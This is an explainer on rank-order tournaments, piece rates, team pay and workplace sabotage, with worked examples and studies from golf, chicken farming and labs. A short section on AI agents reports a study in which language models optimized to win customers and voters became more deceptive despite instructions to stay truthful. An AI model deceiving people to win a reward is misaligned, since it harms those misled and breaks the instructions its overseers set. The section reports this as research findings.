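# Tournament pay, team pay and sabotage within organizations

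## How do rank pay, individual pay and team pay differ?

Employers may pay a fixed wage, pay for what each person produces, pay for what the whole group produces, or give the largest rewards to those who rank highest among their colleagues. Economists compare these arrangements within agency theory, which studies how a principal, such as an employer, can get agents, such as employees, to act in its interest when it cannot fully see what they do. The choice of scheme affects how hard people work and how they treat one another, since a worker may gain from helping a colleague under one scheme and from hiding a file the colleague needs under another.

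### The principal's problem

Effort is a burden to the person who makes it, and the employer often cannot observe it. The labor economist Edward Lazear gives two examples in *Incentive Contracts* (1986). A taxi driver can sleep on the job because nobody is watching. A mechanic can replace several parts to fix what was perhaps a simple fault, and even a customer standing in the garage cannot judge whether the work was necessary.

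Output is easier to see than effort, but it also depends on luck. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the founding paper on pay by rank, assume that an employer sees how much each worker produced but cannot tell how much of it came from the worker's investment in skill and how much from luck. A salesperson with poor figures may have been idle or had a bad territory.

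If employers could easily observe effort, most of this difficulty would go away. Lazear imagines a firm that can count the calories each worker burns but cannot separate one worker's output from another's. Paying for each unit of effort would then lead workers to put in exactly the right amount, without bearing any risk from bad luck. Hours are the usual measure of effort, but a rather poor one, because people can vary how hard they work in an hour.

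### Four schemes and one question

A piece rate pays workers in proportion to their own measured output, for example a fixed sum per shirt sewn. A tournament pays workers by their rank among competitors, regardless of their absolute output. The employer sets a winner's prize and a loser's prize in advance, and the worker who produces more gets the larger one, however small the margin. The difference between the two prizes is the prize spread. Team pay depends on the output of the whole group, as when colleagues divide a share of profits equally. Flat pay is a fixed wage that does not vary with anyone's output.

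These schemes differ in how a worker's pay changes when a colleague does better. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of agency theory, defines three types of pay using two workers who each either succeed or fail. With one worker's result held fixed, that worker's pay is relative if the colleague's success lowers it, collective if the colleague's success raises it, and independent if the colleague's result makes no difference. The test applies both when the worker succeeds and when the worker fails. To count as relative, a scheme must lower pay in at least one of those cases and raise it in neither.

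Suppose a tournament between two workers pays 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and settles ties by coin toss. A piece rate pays a worker 50 for each success. Team pay adds 50 to a shared pot for each success and splits the pot equally. A flat wage pays each worker 50. When both workers succeed, each earns 50 on average under every scheme, but the amounts differ when only one succeeds.

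| Scheme | Pay of a successful worker whose colleague fails | Pay when both succeed | Effect of the colleague's success | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 100 | 50 on average | Lowers pay | Sabotage; collusion |
| Piece rate | 50 | 50 | None | Neglect of helping |
| Team pay | 25 | 50 | Raises pay | Free riding |
| Flat pay | 50 | 50 | None | Free riding; neglect of helping |

When a worker fails, the colleague's success also lowers tournament pay, from an average of 50 to 0, and raises team pay, from 0 to 25. Piece-rate pay stays at 0 and the flat wage at 50.

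Sabotage is a deliberate act that lowers a rival's output, or the record of it, and requires the saboteur to give something up. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out in *Sabotage in Contests* that tournaments give contestants a reason to do this because their chances of winning add up to one, so anything that reduces a rival's chance raises someone else's. They distinguish sabotage from spite, which need not bring any material gain, and from cheating that only inflates the cheat's own result, such as doping.

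A tournament also gives workers a reason to collude, which means agreeing, explicitly or tacitly, to gain at the expense of the employer or outsiders. Because the prizes are fixed, two workers have the same chance of winning if they both take it easy as if they both exhaust themselves. Fleckinger and colleagues compare this to collusion between rival firms that would otherwise compete fiercely.

Under a piece rate, a colleague's success neither raises nor lowers a worker's pay. Workers therefore have no reason to sabotage each other, but they lose earnings when they spend time helping. Lazear adds that a piece rate encourages speed at the expense of quality when the employer can count units but cannot check their quality. An hourly worker told to make goods of a given standard has no such reason to rush, but also has no financial reason to do much work, whether on their own tasks or a colleague's.

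Of the four schemes, only team pay directly rewards help, because an employee's pay rises when a colleague does better. Its weakness is free riding, in which employees do less because they share the benefit of their work with others but bear all the effort themselves. The problem is worse under flat pay, where the employer gets the whole benefit of extra work.

People admit to withholding help more readily than they admit to sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1998 survey of Australian employees by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey, which found that employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. That fits the table, although refusing to help is much milder than sabotage.

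Besides using these four schemes, an employer can pay each worker according to the gap between that worker's output and the team average. This is still relative pay, since a colleague's success raises the average, but it depends on the size of the gap and not just on rank. Employers can also mix schemes, for instance by adding a group bonus to a promotion contest. The effect of a colleague's success then depends on how much weight each scheme has in the mix.

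### Why link one worker's pay to another's?

Given the temptations, an employer needs a reason to compare workers. In the theory of Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), competition among agents has no value in itself, and comparing them helps only by providing information about the part luck played in their results. If every salesperson in a region sells little during a slump, the employer can tell from their colleagues' figures that the slump, not idleness, explains any one person's bad year. A ranking removes the slump from the comparison because it lowers everyone's sales alike.

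Rank pay filters out only the luck that workers share. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) describe a tournament as judging each worker against a random standard, the opponent's output. That standard is informative when the same events affect both workers' output. When each worker's luck is independent, the opponent's luck only adds noise to the worker's pay, and the employer does better with separate contracts if workers dislike risk.

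Whether relative or collective pay is the cheaper way to induce effort also depends on how one worker's effort affects another's results. Fleckinger and colleagues consider two retailers who sell a manufacturer's goods. If both sell the same product, each retailer's effort takes customers from the other. High sales at one are then a sign that the other slackened, so relative pay is cheaper. If the products complement each other, effort by one brings customers to both, and collective pay is cheaper.

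Lazear and Rosen argue that judging which of two people did better can be cheaper than measuring how much each produced. They use this to explain why firms typically pay salespeople by the piece, since their output is easy to count, while executives compete for promotion.

### Tournaments in practice

Promotion has the structure of a tournament, though few firms call their pay system one. Green and Stokey note that when a hierarchy is fixed, employees on one level compete for a smaller, fixed number of posts on the next, so to be promoted they must do better than their peers. Lazear and Rosen point to the vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president. Skill does not triple in a day, so they read the president's salary as a prize that works largely by motivating employees lower down who hope to win it.

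Forced ranking makes the contest explicit, because managers must rank employees against each other however well they all perform. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft under its former chief executive Steve Ballmer. The top performers received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. An engineer there said that people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts" and that some quietly withheld information. This anecdote comes from press coverage in 2013 and doesn't show how common the behavior was.

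A bonus pool works the same way when its total is fixed and managers divide it by rank, because a larger bonus for one person means smaller ones for the rest. A fixed total also prevents employers from saving money by underrating everyone, which they can do when they owe separate bonuses and performance is a matter of judgment. As Fleckinger and colleagues explain, an employer who has committed to a prize must pay it to somebody. If the pool grows with company profits, part of it is team pay, and a colleague's success enlarges the pool but reduces everyone else's share of it.

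### A two-worker example

The following numerical example compares the schemes on equal terms. It follows Lazear's model but uses a specific cost of effort instead of his general one. Two identical workers each produce output equal to effort plus luck. Luck averages zero, each unit of output is worth 1, and effort of *e* costs the worker *e*²/100 in the same money. The workers care about their average pay minus this cost and do not mind risk. For now, neither can affect the other's output.

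Effort becomes steadily more expensive. Raising it from 10 to 11 costs about 0.2, and raising it from 50 to 51 costs about 1. In general, a little more effort costs 2*e*/100, or *e*/50, per unit. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to the value of output on average, so more effort is worthwhile as long as *e*/50 is below 1. The efficient level is therefore

*e*/50 = 1, which gives *e* = 50.

At that level, a worker produces 50 on average at a cost of 25, a net gain of 25. Effort of 40 produces 40 at a cost of 16, and effort of 60 produces 60 at a cost of 36. Both give a net gain of 24, so 10 units too much effort is as wasteful as 10 units too little.

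The benchmark of 50 is the same under every pay scheme, because pay only moves money between the employer and the workers. The scheme does change how much effort the workers choose. The employer cannot demand effort of 50, because an output of 50 could come from effort of 50 and average luck, or from effort of 30 and good luck that adds 20.

### What counts as pay for an AI agent?

The example assumes a worker who weighs pay against effort. It is less obvious what counts as pay for an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with some independence). One kind of reward is a training signal. The developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The other kind is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as a promise of a bonus, and doesn't change the weights.

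AI models can also be trained with tournament rewards. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, takes a group of attempts by one model and, in its most thorough version, compares each attempt with all the others. An attempt's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so beating six of eight others earns 0.75. *RRC* (2026) likewise compares a model's responses to the same input and bases rewards on the number of wins. In both methods, an attempt scores lower when the others are better, just as a worker's chance of promotion falls when colleagues do better. But the attempts all come from the same model, so this scoring does not by itself set one agent against another.

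Promising a language model payment in its prompt can have no effect on its performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer, a difference well within chance. But the models had little room to try harder, because the experimenters capped the length of every answer and set reasoning effort to "high" on the models where it was adjustable. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), by contrast, argues that it is reasonable to model AI agents in general as weighing payment against the cost of a task, because their providers face that trade-off and pass it on through design or training. Its evidence includes the effort setting in Anthropic's coding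 agent Claude Code, which defaults to a middle level. The two positions are compatible if agents economize on effort because of their providers' choices and not because of promises in the prompt.

Stated payoffs can matter more when an agent has a choice to make. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent either earn 0.35 on its own task or pay a fee to uncover a hazard facing another agent, which secured a team reward worth 1 in total. With a fee of 0.10, uncovering the hazard earned the agent more only if its share of the team reward exceeded 0.45. Across nine fees, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share on average. Anthropic's Fable 5 identified the better-paying action every time, yet it uncovered the hazard in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. Fable 5 did respond to the fee in a fuller version of the game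 without scripted partners, where its rate of checking fell from 55.6% to 5.6% as the fee rose from zero to 0.15.

Training a model on a reward can lead it to violate instructions that conflict with that reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales setting, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Such deception emerged even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

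## Why does paying by rank raise effort?

Under rank pay, a worker who tries harder is more likely to win the larger prize. This incentive is stronger when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is wider and when a little extra effort improves the odds more. Lazear and Rosen combined these two factors in a formula for how far apart an employer should set the prizes. They wrote about investment in skill over a career, but the algebra is the same for effort. The model in this section leaves out sabotage and collusion.

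### From prizes to effort

Take two identical workers, a winner's prize *W*₁ and a loser's prize *W*₂. If *P* is a worker's chance of winning, the worker expects to end up with

*P* × *W*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *W*₂ − cost of effort.

Put differently, the worker gets the loser's prize in any case, plus a chance *P* of the prize spread, minus the cost of effort. Extra effort does nothing to the prizes, so its only benefit is a higher *P*. The worker keeps adding effort until

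prize spread × gain in the chance of winning from one more unit = cost of one more unit.

Luck determines how large that gain is. If both workers have made the same effort, one more unit changes the result only when luck would otherwise have put the rival ahead by less than one unit. The probability of such a near miss is roughly the height, at zero, of the probability curve for the difference between the two workers' luck. This height is called the density at zero, or *g*(0). Identical workers who face the same prizes choose the same effort, so the condition becomes

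(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = marginal cost of effort.

When two evenly matched workers work equally hard, each wins half the time, and luck alone decides the winner. Their extra effort hasn't improved either one's chances, but each keeps working hard because a worker who did less would win less often. The employer gets the extra output from both.

Only the spread matters for effort. Adding 20 to both prizes makes the job more attractive without making anyone work harder.

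### Setting the prizes

In the two-worker example, a little more effort costs *e*/50 per unit and the efficient level is 50. Suppose that each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25, so that about two thirds of the time it adds or subtracts less than 25 units. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of 25 × √2, or about 35.4, and its density at zero is

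1 / (35.4 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.01128.

One more unit of effort therefore raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to about 51.1%. At effort of 50 that unit costs 1, so the spread must satisfy

spread × 0.01128 = 1, which gives a spread of about 88.6.

Competition between employers sets the level of the prizes by pushing average pay up to the average value of output, here 50. The winner gets 50 + 44.3 = 94.3 and the loser gets 50 − 44.3 = 5.7. After the effort cost of 25, each worker expects a net gain of 25. A piece rate of 1 per unit would lead to the same effort and expected gain.

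An employer could get more output from a wider spread, but the workers would be worse off. A spread of 120 leads to effort of about 67.7, which costs each worker 45.8. Even if the employer pays out the whole value of output, each worker's net gain falls to 21.9. A competitor could then hire these workers away by offering a smaller spread and less effort.

### How much luck does a tournament need?

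When luck matters more, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less. Lazear and Rosen conclude that the stakes must rise to compensate. The table gives the prizes that would call for an effort of 50 at three levels of luck. The last column shows what a worker could expect from doing nothing while the rival makes an effort of 50, compared with 25 in every row for working as hard as the rival.

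| Standard deviation of each worker's luck | Spread needed | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Expected gain from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.4 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 25 | 88.6 | 94.3 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 177.2 | 138.6 | −38.6 | 3.9 |

If the standard deviation were 50, the loser would have to pay the employer 38.6. Few employers could collect that, so in practice very noisy work limits the incentives they can offer.

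With a standard deviation of 10, the scheme breaks down for the opposite reason. A worker who does nothing will almost certainly lose, but the loser's prize of 32.3 is worth more than the 25 he would get by working. If one worker gives up, the other can win about nine times in ten with an effort of only 20, which is low enough to give the first worker a reason to return and beat it. Each then tries to outdo the other until winning is no longer worth the effort and one gives up again, so no pair of effort levels is stable. In this example, the problem arises when the standard deviation falls below about 14. Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that contests are feasible "only when chance is a significant factor."

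Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) note in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that large contests can fail in the same way. They also show that the best way to divide a fixed sum among several contestants depends on the kind of luck involved. With normally distributed luck, giving everything to the winner produces the most effort. In work where a few results are enormous, such as book sales, the top performer is often so far ahead that a little more effort by anyone else would not change who comes first. Also offering smaller prizes for lower ranks then motivates people better, and in extreme cases the best scheme rewards everyone except the person in last place.

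### When does rank pay beat a piece rate?

If workers do not mind risk, a well-designed tournament and a piece rate give the same result, so an employer needs another reason to choose between them. One reason is that judging rank costs less than measuring output, which Lazear and Rosen see as why executives compete for promotion. Ranking also removes some measurement errors. For example, a supervisor who marks everyone harshly lowers all the scores but does not change their order.

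The other reason is risk. In the example, pay has a standard deviation of 25 under the piece rate and 44.3 in the tournament, so workers who dislike risk would prefer the piece rate. Luck that all workers share, such as a slump, makes piece-rate pay more variable but doesn't affect tournament pay. Once this shared luck has a standard deviation above about 37, the piece rate is riskier than the tournament.

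An employer could instead pay a bonus for beating a fixed target. With a target of 50 and no shared luck, a spread of about 62.7 is enough, because only one person's luck affects the result. But in a slump, even hard workers miss the target.

Green and Stokey show that when workers dislike risk and luck affects each worker's output independently, an employer can do better than any tournament by using individual contracts. For each level of output, the contract guarantees the average benefit a worker would have got from that output in the tournament. Workers have the same reason to make an effort but no longer risk losing a prize because a rival was lucky, so the employer can pay them less on average.

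The tournament becomes better than individual contracts when shared luck is large enough. Output is then such a poor measure of effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage, under which nobody works hard, while the tournament works as well as before. Green and Stokey also prove that, with enough contestants, a worker's rank almost exactly measures output with the shared luck removed. The employer then does as well as if it could observe the shared luck directly.

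These results assume that shared luck adds to or subtracts from everyone's output. In *Prizes and Incentives* (1983), Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz let shared luck change how much a unit of effort produces, as when an extra sales call brings in more during a boom. Green and Stokey consider the two sets of results hard to compare.

### Unequal workers

Now suppose the workers are not equally able, and one produces 50 units more than the other for the same effort. With the prizes still at 94.3 and 5.7, both cut their effort from 50 to about 18. The stronger worker is likely to win anyway, and the weaker one, who now wins only 8% of the time, is unlikely to catch up by working harder. With an advantage of 25 units, effort falls only to about 39.

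The employer can fix this with a handicap. Adding 50 to the weaker worker's score makes the contest even, and both workers return to an effort of 50. In Lazear and Rosen's model, however, competition between employers leads to a handicap of only about half the gap when abilities are known and not too different. The stronger worker contributes more output and can demand better odds in return. With a full handicap, strong workers would rather compete among themselves.

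Lazear and Rosen show that when employers cannot see ability, weak workers will not choose a separate contest meant for them, because the contest for strong workers offers better prizes at every level of effort. Employers therefore have to screen applicants by credentials or past performance. This sorting makes the theory harder to test, since a contest with large prizes may produce good results only because good workers entered it.

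### Evidence from laboratories, golf and chicken farms

In an early laboratory test, *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987), paid students chose an "effort" number. A higher number raised both their chance of winning and their costs. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, describe the results from the 225 subjects as mixed support for the theory. Students with a cost disadvantage made more effort than the theory predicted, so they were less discouraged than the weaker worker in the example above. Experiments like this can check the formula, but they do not show which scheme an employer should prefer. *Incentives and compensation schemes* points out that the early ones set the pay so that theory predicted the same effort under each scheme.

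Professional golf provides real prizes and a precise measure of performance. Tournaments on the 1984 American men's tour divided prize money by rank in nearly identical proportions, with 18% for the winner and 10.8% for the runner-up, so a larger total meant wider gaps between ranks. Ehrenberg and Bognanno compared 39 tournaments, adjusting for the course, the weather and players' ability. They found that scores over the four rounds were 1.1 strokes lower, and therefore better, when total prize money was $100,000 higher.

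Ehrenberg and Bognanno argue that even professionals hold something back because concentration is hard to sustain over four days of play. The timing of the effect fits that explanation. Prize money made almost no difference in the first two rounds, but in the last round, players did better when they had more to gain from moving up. Climbing from third to second was worth 4.0% of the total prize money, while climbing from 23rd to 22nd was worth only 0.1%. On most measures, a player whose potential gain was one standard deviation above average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower. The pattern appeared only among players already sure of entry to the next year's tournaments. The others also had to worry about keeping their place on the tour, so they had more at stake than the prize for a single event.

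The estimate for total prize money is based on many scores, but it is less certain than that implies because everyone in a tournament plays for the same purse. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno treated each tournament as a single observation, the effect was as large as before but only marginally statistically significant. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited*, found the same pattern on the 1987 European tour. But Melton (1999) cites another golf study, by Orszag, in which total prize money had no significant effect.

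Golf scores are also an imperfect guide to effort, since people can try harder and play worse. University of Arkansas' *Workers May 'Choke' Under Pressure of Non-Monetary Incentives* describes a study that compared the same tournaments in consecutive years, when prize money was similar but the points available toward a place in the Ryder Cup, a prestigious team event, differed. The chance to earn more points made players perform worse, and the effect was largest for those who needed the points most.

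Chicken farming allows a test of the claim that only the spread matters. *Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) studied American growers who raised broiler chickens for a processing company under rank pay. The data cover 75 growers and 1,174 flocks between 1981 and 1985, according to *Turniertheorie* (Kirstein, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the study. The company ranked growers by their cost per pound of chicken, mainly for feed, and divided them into quarters. Each step up a quarter earned another 0.3 cents a pound.

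When the company raised pay in the bottom quarter from 2.45 to 2.6 cents and left the steps unchanged, performance did not change, as the theory predicts. This is fairly weak support, because a 6% rise in base pay might have had little effect under many theories. The steps stayed the same size the whole time the company paid by rank, so the study could not test whether a larger spread produces more effort.

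Knoeber and Thurman found that the company gave its better growers larger flocks. This acted as a handicap, because larger flocks tended to have worse results. In June 1984 the company began paying growers according to how far their costs were from the average, which rewards improvement at every rank. Kirstein reports that the handicapping then decreased, which makes sense if its purpose had been to keep contests close.

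### Incentive or self-selection?

None of these field studies assigned people to prizes at random. *Incentives versus sorting in tournaments* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2011) did so in an introductory microeconomics course. Students first chose a contest with a low, medium or high prize for the best score on the final exam. The experiment then compared students who competed for the prize with a control group who had made the same choice.

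Leuven and colleagues found that competing had no effect on students' study effort or exam results. The only exception was attendance at the first class meeting after students learned whether they were in a contest. Students in contests with larger prizes did perform better, but comparison with the control groups showed that this was entirely because stronger students chose those contests.

This is the strongest evidence here that simple comparisons can mistake talent for motivation, but it is weaker evidence against the theory itself. Only the top student in each contest won anything, so most entrants may have had almost no chance, and the formula predicts little extra effort from them. The exam also mattered for reasons other than the prize. In golf, Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that larger prizes attracted better players, but correcting statistically for who entered did not change their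 estimates. This selection is also less of a problem for their last-round result, because everyone has already entered by then.

In a more recent experiment, Choudhary, Gabriel and Rickman (2020, *Individual incentives and workers' contracts*) studied 72 fruit pickers in Pakistan who normally earned a fixed 150 rupees a day, about $1.45. After four weeks on fixed pay, the pickers spent two weeks in a daily tournament with extra prizes of 150, 100 and 75 rupees for the top three. For the next two weeks, a bonus of 0.25 rupees for every kilogram above 600 replaced the prizes. Hourly output was about 30% higher under the two incentive schemes than under fixed pay. It was 8% to 25% higher under the per-kilogram bonus than in the tournament, depending on the method of analysis.

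Pickers on long-term contracts, who had worked together for some time, produced 20% to 25% less under rank pay than under the piece rate. The slowest of them produced about half as much, while the fastest showed no detectable difference. Seasonal pickers, who had not worked together before, produced about the same amount under both schemes. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that the long-term pickers soon realized who would win, and the rest stopped trying. In support of this, a long-term picker who finished far behind the winner one day tended to pick less the next.

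The schemes ran one after another, and no group stayed on fixed pay for comparison, so some of the 30% gain may reflect practice or changing conditions. Practice is less likely to explain why the piece rate did better than the tournament, since the seasonal pickers went through the schemes in the same order and showed no such improvement.

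## When does paying by rank make sabotage worthwhile?

A worker can come first by producing more than colleagues or by making them produce less. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, added the second option to the tournament model. He concluded that the best gap between winners' and losers' pay is smaller when workers can sabotage one another.

### One prize spread, two incentives

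In Lazear's model, a worker's output equals the worker's own effort minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck. An extra unit of effort puts the worker one unit further ahead. So does an extra unit of sabotage, because the rival falls one unit further behind. Both raise the chance of winning by the same amount, the *g*(0) of the earlier formula. As Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, set out, workers add effort and sabotage until

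(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage.

An employer who widens the spread therefore gets more of both.

Suppose that in the two-worker example, sabotage of *s* costs the saboteur *s*²/25, four times as much as the same amount of effort. With the spread at 88.6, each worker still makes an effort of 50 but also destroys 12.5 units of the other's output. The sabotage cancels out, so each still wins half the time, but output per worker falls from 50 to 37.5. After costs of 25 for effort and 6.25 for sabotage, the net gain per worker is 6.25, compared with 25 when sabotage was impossible.

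The best spread is now about 53.2. Effort falls to 30 and sabotage to 7.5, which leaves output of 22.5 and a net gain of 11.25. Each extra unit of effort comes with a quarter of a unit of sabotage, so it adds only 0.75 to output, while the worker bears the cost of 1.25 units of activity. At an effort of 50, the last unit of each activity costs 1, so workers bear an extra cost of 1.25 to add 0.75 to output. At an effort of 30, the last unit costs 0.6, so the extra cost equals the 0.75 added to output.

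Personnel managers often defend pay compression, meaning small differences between high and low earners, as a way to avoid conflict among workers. Lazear pointed out that compression may also annoy the better workers, so its effect on morale is unclear. He instead favored compression because it reduces sabotage, an argument that applies only among workers who compete with each other. A large pay gap between a firm's drivers and its accountants gives neither group a reason to sabotage the other.

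The example also assumes that a very small act of sabotage costs the worker almost nothing, so any spread produces some sabotage. Conscience or fear of dismissal could make even the first unit costly. If that unit cost 0.5, nobody would sabotage until the spread passed 44.3, and by then the employer would already be getting an effort of 25. Better detection and harsher punishment therefore let an employer offer larger prizes without provoking sabotage.

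Workers can gain from sabotage even without a tournament if their employer might later change how it rewards team members. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) analyzes workers who sabotage teammates to get the team's owner to adopt a pay structure that suits them better. An owner who commits to paying everyone the same removes that motive, even when team members differ in ability and contribution.

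### Hawks and doves

Lazear called workers who find it easy to harm a colleague "hawks" and those who find it hard "doves." Suppose a hawk with the sabotage costs above competes against a dove who never sabotages, again for a spread of 88.6. Both make an effort of about 47. The hawk also destroys about 12 units of the dove's output and wins 63% of the time.

An employer would like to keep the two types apart, with a spread of 88.6 for doves and 53.2 for hawks. But a hawk would rather join the doves, where the prize is bigger and the odds of winning are better. Employers therefore have to screen people, as they do for differences in ability, and Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that tools such as assessment centers do this imperfectly.

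If firms promote the winners of contests, hawks will come to dominate the upper ranks. Amegashie (2013), in an earlier survey also called *Sabotage in Contests*, reports Lazear's suggestion that firms may do better to pay senior managers for their individual output, which gives them no reason to sabotage. This advice is difficult to apply because executives' individual output is hard to measure.

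Keeping candidates for promotion apart can also reduce sabotage. Amegashie recounts Lazear's example of the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from a subsidiary. Candidates who all worked at head office seemed more likely to sabotage each other.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for hawks among 1,861 white-collar employees of large Japanese firms in five industries. They inferred hawkishness from six survey questions, including whether employees expected promotion and how much they valued cooperation. Better-paid employees were more hawkish, even after controlling for age, sex and industry, as one would expect if hawks win promotions. But the questions measure ambition at least as much as willingness to sabotage, and ambitious people may earn more for other reasons. In industries with more hawks, pay varied less among employees in their thirties,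 which Tachibanaki and Takeuchi interpreted as a defense against sabotage. But pay varied more among employees in their forties, and five industries are too few to establish either pattern.

### A contest between three agents

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested a three-agent version of the model in a laboratory experiment. Sabotage rose with the spread between the winner's and loser's prizes, though less steeply than predicted. Each agent chooses an effort *e*, which costs *e*²/70, and a level of sabotage *s*, which costs *s*²/20 and takes *s* units off the output of both rivals. Harbring and Irlenbusch made sabotage cost more than effort because real saboteurs have to hide what they do. Luck adds or subtracts up to 60 units, with every value equally likely. The agent with the highest output gets the winner's prize, and the other two get the loser's prize.

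When all three behave alike, one more unit of effort raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/120. One more unit of sabotage has the same effect, because pulling both rivals down by one unit gives the agent the same lead as moving up by one. If the spread is *D*, either unit is worth *D*/120 to the agent, who compares this with its cost:

*D*/120 = 2*e*/70, which gives *e* = 7*D*/24

*D*/120 = 2*s*/20, which gives *s* = *D*/12.

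Each agent suffers sabotage from two rivals, so average net output per agent is

7*D*/24 − 2 × *D*/12 = *D*/8.

The table shows the predictions for the spreads in the experiment. Each unit of output was worth 3 to the principal, and the last column is the value of an agent's net output minus the agent's costs.

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage against each rival | Net output | Value of output minus costs |
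|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 14.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 21.6 |
| 144 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 21.6 |
| 192 | 56 | 16 | 24 | 14.4 |

Output rises all the way down the table, but the gain after costs is highest at a spread of 120. Beyond that, the extra output is worth less than what the agents give up to produce it and to sabotage each other. The principal in this model would still choose a spread of 192, because it does not bear the agents' costs. In Lazear's model, employers compete for workers and so must take those costs into account.

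The figures for a spread of 192 are approximate. If both rivals behaved as predicted, an agent could gain about 1.2 by cutting effort to 25 and sabotage to 7, because the much lower costs would outweigh the smaller chance of winning. At the smaller spreads, no agent can gain by departing from the prediction.

### When does a wider spread reduce output?

In this model, agents make 3.5 units of effort for every unit of sabotage. A wider spread therefore raises output only if each agent has fewer than 3.5 rivals. With five agents and a spread of 96, effort is still 28 and sabotage is still 8, but each agent now suffers sabotage from four rivals:

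28 − 4 × 8 = −4.

The group destroys more than it produces. These figures are slightly off because an agent could gain a little by cutting back. The prediction is exact at a spread of 72, where net output is still negative (21 − 4 × 6 = −3).

Sabotage can do the same damage in a smaller group if it costs less. If its cost is halved to *s*²/40, three agents competing for a spread of 96 still make an effort of 28 but double their sabotage to 16, so net output is 28 − 2 × 16 = −4.

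Where sabotage is a serious threat, narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers reduces the damage, and it is best not to run a tournament at all. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that Robert Drago and Geoffrey Turnbull reached this conclusion in 1991 and advised employers to set the gap to zero and look for another way to motivate people.

### Refusing help and misreporting

The easiest way to hold a colleague back is often to refuse to cooperate or to conceal useful information. Harbring and Irlenbusch count both as sabotage, along with passing on false information and destroying tools that others need. Refusing to help leaves little evidence and saves the time that helping would have taken.

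In the two-worker example, helping a colleague produce 10 more units cuts the helper's chance of winning from 50% to about 39%. With a spread of 88.6, the helper's expected pay falls by almost 10, nearly as much as the help is worth to the firm. Under a piece rate, the helper would lose only the time it took. Rank pay can therefore stop people from helping each other even if they would never damage anyone's work.

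Misreporting is also easy when colleagues rate each other's work. Marking a rival down takes no more time than giving an honest score, and the rater can pass it off as a difference of opinion. A false rating can get the wrong person promoted, even though it destroys no output directly. People also have less reason to work hard if their rivals can hide how well they did.

Amegashie repeats a third-hand story from the magazine editor John Dvorak about a friend who won promotion by breaking into the office messaging system. The friend read everyone's memos, sabotaged shared software and altered appointment calendars.

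### Why does group size matter?

In Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, one act of sabotage harms every rival at once, as when an employee hoards information that all the others need. The model does not describe sabotage that harms only one colleague, such as deleting that person's file.

Sabotage aimed at one person also helps the victim's other rivals, so the saboteur bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, a study of lobbying, Konrad (2000) concludes that sabotage against particular rivals is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few contestants.

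A unit of effort improves a contestant's position against every rival. Its benefit equals the sum of the benefits of sabotaging each rival separately by one unit, as *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) proves for three contestants. If all contestants are evenly matched, a unit of sabotage against one rival is therefore worth half as much as a unit of effort when there are three contestants, and a quarter as much when there are five.

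Sabotage does much less damage if each unit can hit only one rival and the cost depends on an agent's total sabotage. With three agents and a spread of 192, each agent loses 8 units to sabotage instead of the earlier 32, and net output is 48 instead of 24. With five agents and a spread of 96, the loss falls from 32 units to 2, and net output is 26 instead of −4.

Adding contestants therefore worsens the sabotage problem when one act harms every rival and eases it when an act harms only one. If even the first unit of sabotage aimed at one person has a downside for the saboteur, a large enough group will have no such sabotage. Hiring from outside also discourages sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which a firm considers external candidates when its own perform poorly. Effort helps an employee beat both outsiders and colleagues, but sabotage can harm only colleagues.

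### Who gets sabotaged, and who gets promoted?

A worker who can choose whom to sabotage will usually pick the strongest rival. To win promotion, the worker has to beat everyone, and anyone who beats the strongest rival has probably beaten the weaker ones too, so holding back a weak colleague rarely changes who wins. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that more capable employees face more sabotage and, as a result, may not have the best chance of promotion.

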